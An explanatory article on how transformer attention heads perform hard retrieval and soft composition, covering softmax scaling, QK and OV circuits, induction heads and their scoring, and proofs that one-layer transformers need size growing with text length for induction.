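# Hard retrieval and soft composition: how transformer attention copies and combines earlier context to predict the next token

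## What does an attention head compute, and what do "hard" and "soft" mean?

Hard retrieval and soft composition are two ways that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can use earlier text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head gives each position a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. In hard retrieval, nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token or a small selected set, and the head retrieves information from there. In soft composition, several tokens get weights well above 0, and the head passes on a weighted average of their information. The same formula produces both behaviours. The names come from *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which proved that,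 under suitable conditions, training splits the parameters of a single attention layer into one component for each.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probability of the first token, that of the second given the first, that of the third given the first two, and so on. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next in a large corpus as probable as possible.

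Each token starts as an embedding, a vector looked up in a learned table, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, and language models later adopted it with changes. The heads and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Both models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) have a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per position and 64 heads per layer, each working in only 64 dimensions. A head therefore reads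 from and writes to a small part of the stream, and two heads can easily use parts that don't interfere.

At the last position, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The residual stream is a sum, and apart from a rescaling step the matrix acts on it linearly, so each token's logit is also a sum, with one contribution from each head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular head raised a particular token's logit.

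Without attention, a transformer couldn't use earlier context to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can only use the present token. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### One head, step by step

A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices. From the current position it computes a query, **q**. From each position *j* up to and including the current one it computes a key, **k**ⱼ, and a value, **v**ⱼ. The query and the keys determine the weights, and the values are what the head averages:

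score: sⱼ = (**q** · **k**ⱼ) / √d

weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

result: Σⱼ aⱼ **v**ⱼ

Here d is the number of dimensions in a query or key. The middle line is the softmax again, but over positions in the text instead of vocabulary entries. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights 0, so the head can't use later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation so far, for all positions at once, as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. A fourth matrix then maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream.

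The division by √d affects how hard or soft attention is. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 dimensions, typical scores would be around 8 or −8 even before training, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on whichever token happened to score highest. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this pushes the softmax into a region where gradients, the signals that training follows, become extremely small. Dividing the scores by √64, or 8, brings the variance back to 1.

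If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives a blend that comes mostly from the first token. Multiplying all three scores by 5 raises the first token's weight above 99%.

| Scores | Softmax weights | Equal share among ties | Single winner (leftmost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
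| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00002 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because the ratio between two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 makes one weight 2.7 times the other, and a difference of 5 makes it 148 times the other. The architecture has no separate modes for retrieval and blending, and one head can do either, depending on the text.

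How big a gap is big enough depends on the competition. A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a multiplier that guarantees weights within a tolerance ε of a single winner among n tokens: (ln(n−1) − ln ε) divided by the gap between the top two scores. With a gap of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, three tokens call for a multiplier of 5.3 and a thousand tokens for 11.5. (The example above gets by with 5 because its third token scores lower still; the lemma allows for the worst case, in which all the losers tie for second place.)

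The scale of the scores can also be learned during training. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), each layer learns its own temperature, the number that divides the scores, from its input. The rationale is that lower layers may benefit from softer weights and higher layers from sharper ones. The temperature needed lower and upper limits, because without them it drifted and performance suffered.

### Hard attention as a limit

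Softmax is hard to prove theorems about, so theorists often replace it with a simpler rule. In unique hard attention, the highest-scoring position gets all the weight, and a rule such as "take the leftmost" breaks ties. In averaging hard attention, if r positions tie for the highest score, each gets a weight of 1/r. All other positions get a weight of exactly 0 in both versions.

Softmax attention approaches averaging hard attention as the multiplier grows without bound or, equivalently, as the temperature falls to 0. It does not approach the single-winner version because, as the last row of the table shows, two equal scores stay equal whatever the multiplier, so softmax gives them equal weight instead of selecting the left one. For this reason, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, reserve the term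 "hardmax attention" for the averaging version and remark that the single-winner ("unique") variants have no direct connection to softmax.

The rule for ties affects what a head can compute, as Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*. Several positions can match a query equally well but hold different values, all of which may matter. A head that picks a single winner can look up only one of those values and cannot add them up. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), transformer encoders (models that process a whole input at once) with leftmost-hard attention cannot tell whether most of the bits in a string are 1s, while softmax and averaging hard attention both make counting possible. But *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that averaging hard attention cannot express unequal weights, such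 as the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the example. A result about either version of hard attention therefore does not automatically carry over to a trained model.

A trained softmax never quite reaches hard attention. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a softmax weight cannot be exactly 0 unless a mask makes it so, or exactly 1 unless there is only one position. This is because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

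Real systems depart from this mathematics in a few ways. Computers round numbers, and *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that with a fixed number of bits, only a bounded number of softmax weights can differ from 0, however long the text. Some recent models also discard tokens before the softmax. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small scoring module ranks the earlier tokens, and attention runs only over the highest-ranked ones. The cut-off is 2,048 tokens, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), and the GLM-5 models use the same mechanism. Tokens below the cut-off get a weight of exactly 0, and the rest get ordinary soft weights. The gpt-oss models add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1, and a head can in effect attend to nothing.

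The evidence is mixed on whether the small leftover weights matter. In theory, a head can identify its target without being very hard. A lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) shows that, when all vector entries are −1, 0 or 1, the blend identifies the target token's vector exactly if that token has more than two thirds of the weight. Where the target's entry is 1, the blend's entry stays above 1/3; where it is 0, the blend's entry stays between −1/3 and 1/3; and where it is −1, the blend's entry stays below −1/3. A later feed-forward layer can therefore recover the target's vector from the blend. Residual streams in trained models aren't limited to these three values, so we shouldn't assume the two-thirds threshold applies to them.

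In *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) took a translation model with ordinary soft attention and, without retraining it, made each head in the decoder (the half that writes the translation) read only its top-scoring token. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 1.21 points. When they trained the decoder with one-token attention from the start, it scored 27.73 from English to German, compared with 27.55 for the soft original. Extending the restriction to the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, lowered the score to 26.60. So the softly trained decoder relied on its minor weights, although a decoder could learn to do without them. These were small models on one kind of task. "Hard retrieval" here means exactly one token per head, whereas Li and colleagues use the phrase for selecting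 a set.

### Where a head attends and what it passes on

A head's four matrices fall into two pairs, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The query and key matrices (QK) affect only the attention weights, while the value and output matrices (OV) affect only what information the head moves once those weights are set. A thought experiment justifies studying the two circuits separately. In the simplified models they consider, which have attention but no feed-forward layers, if we run a model once, record every head's attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All that remains to study is what each token contributes when a head attends to it.

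The separation causes errors in the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, attending to "keep" has the same effect whatever the current token is, and only the strength of that effect varies. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this type in their one-layer models.

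Attention weights are easy to plot, but the contents that the OV circuit moves are not, and this difference motivates *Legible-by-Construction* (2026). It is probably also why people so often confuse whether a head's weight sits on few positions with whether the head passes on a copy of the token it attends to. A plot of attention weights shows only how the weight is spread over positions.

A head can focus sharply on one token without copying it. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that handle words that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits inconsistently. With a space in front, " Ralph" is one token; without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph", a different token. They also saw heads that attend mainly to the current token and write out something like its negative, perhaps to clear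 space in the residual stream. Other heads attend to sinks, which are tokens that receive weight when a head has nothing useful to read, so a plot of a sink looks like very confident retrieval. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites experiments in which the first token of the text received 47% of the attention, and adding learned gates to the attention layer cut that to under 5%.

A head can also copy a token when its attention is spread evenly. Suppose "cat" stands at four earlier positions and "dog" at one, and the head gives each position a weight of 0.2. Because equal values add up, the head passes on 0.8 of "cat" and 0.2 of "dog". This arithmetic is exact in the one-layer model of Li and colleagues, where the values are the token embeddings. In deeper layers, the four vectors for "cat" have picked up different contexts, so only what they still share adds up in full.

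To find out whether a head copies, we have to examine its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues multiply this circuit out into a table showing how attending to each token changes the logit of every token the model might predict. If tokens tend to raise their own logits, the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain special combinations of tokens) are mostly positive. By that test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying to a significant degree. They acknowledge that the test is imperfect, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. It is also not obvious what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying even though no single token reappears. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence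 of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, so a full check has to cover both circuits. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports such a check for models that fill in masked words.

Treating even a single head as a unit is partly a matter of convenience. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke the attention parameters of a small model into simpler components, and the value components it examined were not confined to particular heads. The same information may therefore travel through more than one head.

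### Two meanings of "composition"

In "soft composition", "soft" refers to mixing tokens. The output in Li and colleagues' model is a convex combination of token embeddings, which is a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A single head in one layer can produce it.

Elhage and colleagues also use "composition" for a head reading from the residual stream something that a head in an earlier layer wrote there. If the earlier output enters through the later head's query or key, it changes where the later head attends. If it enters through the value, it changes what the later head passes on, and the pair behaves like one extra "virtual" head. A one-layer model can blend tokens but has no head composition, because there is no earlier head to read from. Two heads in successive layers can compose in this sense without averaging anything, if each puts all its weight on a single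 token.

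## How do two heads together find and copy an earlier token?

If a text begins "the cat sat because the", a reasonable guess for the next token is "cat", because "cat" followed "the" earlier. To make this guess by copying, a model has to find the earlier "the" and copy the token after it. One attention head normally can't do all of this, but two heads in successive layers can. Elhage and colleagues worked out how in 2021, in a toy model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. The head in the first layer is a previous-token head, which records at each position which token came just before. The head in the second layer is an induction head, which uses these records to find a position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, then copies the token there. The name refers to inductive reasoning, in this case that if B followed A once, it will probably follow A again.

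### The circuit on a short sentence

The toy model puts a special marker at the start of each text, so the example takes up six positions.

| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head | Match for "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | no |
| 1 | the | start marker came before | no |
| 2 | cat | "the" came before | yes |
| 3 | sat | "cat" came before | no |
| 4 | because | "sat" came before | no |
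| 5 | the | "because" came before | no |

The previous-token head ignores what the tokens are and attends by position. In the toy model, each position has a vector built from sine waves, and moving one place along the text amounts to a fixed rotation of that vector. The head's query and key matrices can learn this rotation, so that the query at any position matches the key one place earlier. At position 2, nearly all the weight therefore falls on position 1. The head's OV circuit writes the identity of "the" into the residual stream at position 2, in dimensions that don't interfere with those for "cat". The same thing happens at every other position, whether or not anything later needs the record. (The trained head was a little less exact than this. It attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the present token and the one two places back.)

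In the second layer, the induction head's query at position 5 comes from the current token, "the". Its keys come from the dimensions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 represents "the", the token before "cat". This key matches the query, so position 2 gets a high score. If that score were 8 and the other five were 0, position 2 would receive 99.8% of the weight, which is hard retrieval. The value comes from the dimensions that hold position 2's own token, "cat". The OV circuit passes on "cat" and raises its logit.

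If the model then outputs "cat", the query for "cat" matches the record at position 3, and the head promotes "sat". The circuit can repeat a whole passage this way, one token at a time. It doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though such text looks nothing like the training data and the usual statistics about which words follow which don't help predict it.

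When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the start marker, which acts as an attention sink. The marker's value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position, to show how much information the head moves from each position.

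### Why the head attends to the token after the match

A head that copies "cat" has to read from position 2 or later. The mask stops every position from receiving information from later ones, in every layer, so nothing at position 1 depends on the token at position 2, however deep the model is. If a head matched the later "the" directly with the "the" at position 1, its attention weight would fall on position 1, and a copying OV circuit would raise the logit of "the", giving "the the".

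The key at position 2 therefore has to carry information about the token at position 1. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* why this normally takes two layers. A head computes each score from the vectors at two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. Before any attention, the vector at position 2 reflects only "cat" and perhaps its position. (Later work turned this observation into lower bounds on the size of one-layer models.) Olsson, Elhage and colleagues also point out that "cat" has little effect on where the head attends. If we replace it with "dog", the head still attends to position 2 and copies "dog".

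Olsson and colleagues tested the importance of the shifted key by building the shift into the architecture. In their modified models, the key at each position is a mixture of the ordinary key there and the ordinary key one place earlier:

new kⱼ = m kⱼ + (1 − m) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own m, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models became much better at predicting tokens late in a text than tokens near the start, while ordinary one-layer models hardly improve as the text goes on. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models hardly improve because they lack the shifted key, but it is weaker evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may matter too, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge.

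### Three ways for one head to use another

An attention head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. The standard induction circuit uses K-composition, and we can see why by multiplying out the induction head's attention score.

Let tᵢ be the part of the residual stream at position i that represents the token there, and pᵢ the part that records the token before it. Let M be the matrix that combines the head's query and key matrices. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score from the current position i to an earlier position j is

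(tᵢ + pᵢ) M (tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢ M tⱼ + tᵢ M pⱼ + pᵢ M tⱼ + pᵢ M pⱼ

Suppose M gives a high score when the two things it compares are the same token. Each term then makes the head attend to a different position.

| Term | Earlier head's output enters through | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| tᵢ M tⱼ | neither | an earlier copy of the current token |
| tᵢ M pⱼ | the key | the token after an earlier copy of the current token |
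| pᵢ M tⱼ | the query | an earlier copy of the previous token |
| pᵢ M pⱼ | both | the token after an earlier copy of the previous token |

Only the term tᵢ M pⱼ, which uses the previous-token head's output in the key alone, leads to the token that should come next. Using that output in the query instead shifts the comparison in the wrong direction. Using it in both the query and the key leads to a token that would have been a good prediction one step earlier.

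Using the output of earlier heads in both queries and keys becomes useful for longer matches. Suppose the text contains A B C and later A B. To match on both tokens, the induction head has to compare the current token with the one before C, and the previous token with the one two places before C. The second comparison needs a previous-token head on the query side and a head that attends two places back on the key side. In some other two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend slightly more than one token back, presumably for this purpose.

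Composition through values doesn't change a head's attention weights, so it can't help the induction head find the match, but it can relay information. For example, two previous-token heads in a row bring in the token from two places back. To measure how much such relays matter, Elhage and colleagues froze all the attention weights and removed only the contributions that had passed through the OV circuits of two heads. The model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions that training reduces, hardly changed. They suspect that relays matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

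The researchers inferred which heads were connected from the weights. They multiplied the matrix an earlier head writes through by the matrix a later head reads through, and checked whether the product was larger than for random matrices of the same shape. The original diagram showed strong connections only through keys, and only to one first-layer head, but they later found that a bug in their software had distorted it. The link to the previous-token head remained after the correction, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is a simplification even in a two-layer toy model.

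A replication that appeared alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper gives an idea of how much the simplification leaves out. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two-layer models without feed-forward networks and found the same pair of heads. Scherlis then replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to the start marker and to exact single-token matches avoided about 65%, and adding two-token matches avoided another 10%. The textbook account of the previous-token head is therefore nearly complete, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution comes from something else in its attention pattern.

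### Finding the place by position

Some models can find the same token by using positions instead of shifted keys. At position 5 of the example, a first-layer head attends to the earlier "the" at position 1 and copies only the position vector from there. Position 5 then contains a pointer to position 1. The induction head's query rotates this pointer forward by one place to match the key at position 2, and the head copies "cat" as before. This is composition through queries, and researchers often call it pointer arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

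This route is available only if a head's OV circuit can read and move position vectors. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, so the residual stream contains it. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, and in those that use the popular rotary method of encoding positions, position enters only the calculation of queries and keys, so the first head's values contain no position vector to copy. *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the circuit, adds that the positional version seems to form less easily. A model could in principle work out positions itself and then move them, but the guide's author knew of no evidence of this.

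Both routes put the attention weight on the same token and raise the same logit, so we can't tell which one a model uses from the induction head's behaviour alone. We can tell from the first-layer head it works with, which attends to the previous token in one route and to earlier copies of the current token in the other.

### Reading a copy from the weights

An induction head also has to copy what it finds. Elhage and colleagues check this without running the model on any text, by multiplying four matrices:

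T = (final matrix to logits) × (output matrix) × (value matrix) × (embedding matrix)

This is the full OV matrix, which shows how attending to each token changes every logit. Its columns correspond to attended tokens and its rows to predicted tokens, so its diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, T has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect one by one.

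The eigenvalue test reduces them to a much shorter list. An eigenvector of T is a combination of tokens **v** for which T**v** = λ**v**, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. One eigenvector might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones. A positive λ would mean that attending to plural words raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular ones, and that attending to singular words does the reverse. In a random matrix, about as many eigenvalues are negative as positive, so a large majority of positive ones is unlikely to be an accident. The test also takes little compute. Everything a head moves passes through its 64 dimensions, so T has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and all of them can be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix.

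The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal of T. The test therefore tells us whether tokens raise their own logits on average, which leaves room for exceptions. Here is an invented vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y:

| | Attending to X | Attending to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of X | −1 | −3 |
| Change in the logit of Y | +2 | +4 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, both positive, but a head that attends to X lowers the logit of X and raises that of Y. Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as the diagonal itself or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. These broadly agreed with the eigenvalues, but the researchers did not consider any single measure a fully reliable definition of copying.

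The same test works for the matching half of the circuit. The term tᵢ M pⱼ expands into a table that scores every possible current token against every possible preceding token. Positive eigenvalues mean that the head tends to give higher scores to pairs in which the two tokens are the same. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in both tables. Elhage and colleagues worry that this result is circular, since they selected these heads for their strong composition through keys. They answer that strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. I also see no reason why selecting for it would favor positive eigenvalues in the OV circuits.

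Reading weights this way is much harder in models with feed-forward networks. A token's vector has already changed from its original embedding by the time it reaches a head in a middle layer, and later layers may transform the head's output before it reaches the logits. A table that maps tokens directly to logits omits both changes.

### Two scores on random tokens

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues therefore switched to a definition based on behaviour. They call a head an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They score each property separately.

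The test for prefix matching uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times after a start marker. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight from each token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier repeats. (The paper's written recipe says "preceded the same token", but this contradicts its own definition and would not pick out induction.) Random tokens matter because a head could otherwise score well by attending to words that plausibly come next.

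To measure copying, they again take 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into changes in the logits. This method, known as direct logit attribution, leaves out anything that later layers do with the head's output. They subtract the average change and set negative results to 0, so that only above-average changes count. The copying score compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all tokens in the sample. It ranges from −1, where the head promotes only other tokens, to 1, where it promotes only the attended one.

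A high score on one measure doesn't make a head an induction head. Most heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models copy, but a one-layer model can't contain an induction head. Those heads copy tokens that often follow the current one in general, regardless of what followed it earlier in the text. A head may also attend to the right token without copying it, and its prefix-matching score would still be high because that score depends only on the QK circuit.

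In small models without feed-forward networks, both scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, which suggests that they detect the same mechanism. Some heads clearly score far above chance, but no natural cut-off separates induction heads from the rest. Without a start marker in the test, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low, probably because they had no default token to attend to. Olsson and colleagues say they mistakenly left the marker out of the copying test.

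### Matching related tokens

The dot product of a query and a key varies continuously, so two tokens with similar vectors will partly match. Some overlap is unavoidable, because at most 64 directions in a 64-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. If earlier layers have also given related words similar vectors, the same circuit can implement a looser rule: after A\* B\* … A, predict B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B.

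Olsson and colleagues found heads that seem to work like this in a model with 13 billion parameters. One of them helps with translation. The researchers gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then French, then German. As the model processes the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning comes next. At the German "größte" ("largest"), for instance, the looser rule leads to "temple", and the right continuation is "Tempel". The attention pattern is slightly irregular because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens each word takes.

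Another head appears to match categories. The text consisted of lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. Every line contains a colon, so matching on the colon alone would spread the attention weight over all the earlier numbers, with only about a quarter on lines of the right type. From the colons, the head put about 65% of its weight on the correct positions.

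| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Category matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Olsson and colleagues count all three as induction heads. This is debatable for the translation head, which attends to the right place on random tokens but has a weak direct effect on the attended token's logit. They guess that later layers have to process its output further, which would make sense for a head that finds a word in one language so that the model can produce it in another. The three heads are hand-picked examples, and the researchers could not break down the circuits in a model of this size. It remains a hypothesis that the looser behaviour comes from the same mechanism, applied to more abstract vectors.

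### How researchers use the scores now

The 2021 weight analysis is now mainly of historical interest as a method because it applies cleanly only to toy models, but the behavioural definition is still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines an induction head by the same two conditions. The head gives comparatively high attention weight to the token after the earlier occurrence, and it increases that token's logit.

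Researchers also use the prefix-matching score to follow heads through training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used it to find induction heads in four public Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then removed or duplicated selected training examples and tracked how the score changed. In the smallest model, adding synthetic text with repetitive patterns raised the score from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the training interval they studied. A higher score means that the heads attend more strongly to the right token, but how well they copy it has to be measured separately.

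The main change since 2022 is that researchers expect a single head to explain less. Barez and colleagues describe work with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal vectors into simpler recurring patterns called features. In these analyses, induction heads are parts of wider circuits whose features recur and combine across several layers. As in the toy model, earlier layers move information about context to each position, and later heads use it to determine where to attend. But in a large model, we shouldn't expect one pair of heads to do the whole job.

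## What does retrieval require of an architecture?

The induction circuit has two layers because the key at each position must carry information about the token before it. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that one layer can do the same copying, by any method, only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text, while two layers can be far smaller.

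### Why one small layer is not enough

In the formal version of the task, a model reads n tokens, σ₁ to σₙ. At each position i it has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of σᵢ:

jᵢ = the largest j < i for which σⱼ = σᵢ

output at i = the token at position jᵢ + 1

If there is no earlier copy, the correct output is a special "no match" symbol. Otherwise, the output depends only on the latest match, so this is hard retrieval of a single token.

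The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has a number between 1 and k and must name the bit at that position. Alice can send Bob one message, without knowing his number. She has to send at least k bits, because with fewer there would be more strings than messages, and two different strings would share a message. If Bob's number is a position where those two strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and gets one of them wrong.

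Now suppose that Alice and Bob have a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They use it on a sequence in which their tokens alternate. Bob puts "?" in front of the bit he wants and 0 in front of every other bit, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
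| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The earlier "?" is at position 3 and Alice's second bit follows it, so the correct output at position 7 is the bit Bob wants.

Bob doesn't know Alice's tokens, but he can compute this output from a short summary of them. Each head's result at position 7 has the form

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Z_A is the sum of the exponentials of the scores at Alice's positions, and A is the sum of her value vectors, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. B and Z_B are the same sums for the remaining positions. In a one-layer model, the key and value at a position depend only on that position and the token there. The query comes from the final "?", which both players know. Alice can therefore compute A and Z_A by herself. She sends Bob the average A/Z_A and the logarithm of Z_A, suitably rounded,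 and he combines them with B and Z_B to finish the computation.

For h heads of dimension m and numbers with p bits of precision, her message has C × h × m × p bits, where C is a constant. Since the message needs at least k bits and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens,

h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

The argument fails with a second layer because a previous-token head in the first layer can copy Bob's "?" from position 3 into the vector at position 4, so Alice can't compute her second-layer keys without knowing his tokens. Sanford and colleagues cite a known two-layer construction that works when there are at most n different tokens. Its number of heads and dimension stay constant, and its precision grows only with the logarithm of n. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the size that a one-layer transformer needs, while a two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of extra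 bits of precision.

The theorem is about how a layer's size must grow with the length of the input, and real layers are already large. In a layer with 64 heads of 64 dimensions each, like those of the gpt-oss models, and 16 bits per number, Alice's message would have a few hundred thousand bits by a rough calculation. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a layer of this size that performs induction perfectly on 100,000 tokens. It also doesn't cover a model that is right only most of the time. In practice, the evidence against one layer comes more from experiments, including earlier ones that Sanford and colleagues cite, in which researchers could train two-layer models on the task but had difficulty with one-layer models.

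### Reading is easy if the position is known

One small layer is enough if the input states which position to read. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the model receives a list of N tokens followed by a number and has to output the token at that position. A layer whose width and precision grow with the logarithm of N can do this.

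The construction gives each position its own vector. If these vectors all had to be at right angles, they would need N dimensions, but nearly right angles are good enough, and for these a multiple of log N dimensions suffices. The query then has a dot product of at least 3/4 with the right key and at most 1/4 with every other key. Multiplying the scores by a factor η gives the right token a weight of at least

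exp(3η/4) / (exp(3η/4) + N exp(η/4))

This reaches three quarters when η = 2 ln(3N), which is about 16 for a thousand tokens and 30 for a million. A feed-forward network can then recover the token from the blend.

One layer can also read several known positions at once. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines a sparse averaging task in which each of N positions has a vector and a list of q positions, and the model must output the average of the vectors at the listed positions. A single head can approximate this average as closely as we like by giving each listed position a weight of about 1/q and the others almost nothing. The head needs a dimension equal to the size of the vectors plus a term that grows with q log N, and a precision that grows much more slowly.

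The dependence on q is largely unavoidable. For large q and a text of at least 2q + 1 tokens, Sanford and colleagues prove that no single head can get within 1/(2q) of the right average if its dimension times its precision is below a constant multiple of q. The dimension and precision a head needs therefore depend mainly on how many tokens it has to average, and only weakly on how many it has to ignore. When they trained a head on 20 positions with q = 3, its attention weights came to resemble those in the construction. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) later extended the comparison, for a closely related task, from what a network can represent to what it can learn through gradient training.

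In the induction task, by contrast, the model has to work out the position from the tokens, which is harder. One layer can still do some searching by content. Given a list of whole numbers, a single head of dimension 3 can determine for each number whether adding some number in the list gives a multiple of M, because this only requires comparing pairs. If the sum must involve three numbers from anywhere in the list, Sanford and colleagues prove that the product of the layer's number of heads, dimension and precision must grow almost in proportion to the length of the list.

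If two of the three numbers are neighbours, however, two layers with one small head each are enough. The first layer adds neighbouring numbers and the second searches for a matching pair. The induction circuit divides the work in much the same way. One small layer alone cannot find a position by the token next to it.

### Chains of look-ups

Some predictions take several look-ups in a row. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, gives the example of a Wikipedia article which says that llamas live in herds and that a cria is a baby llama. To predict "herd" in a later sentence about crias, a model can look up crias to find llamas, then look up llamas to find herds. The formal version, k-hop induction, repeats the look-up k times, each time starting from the position the last one reached.

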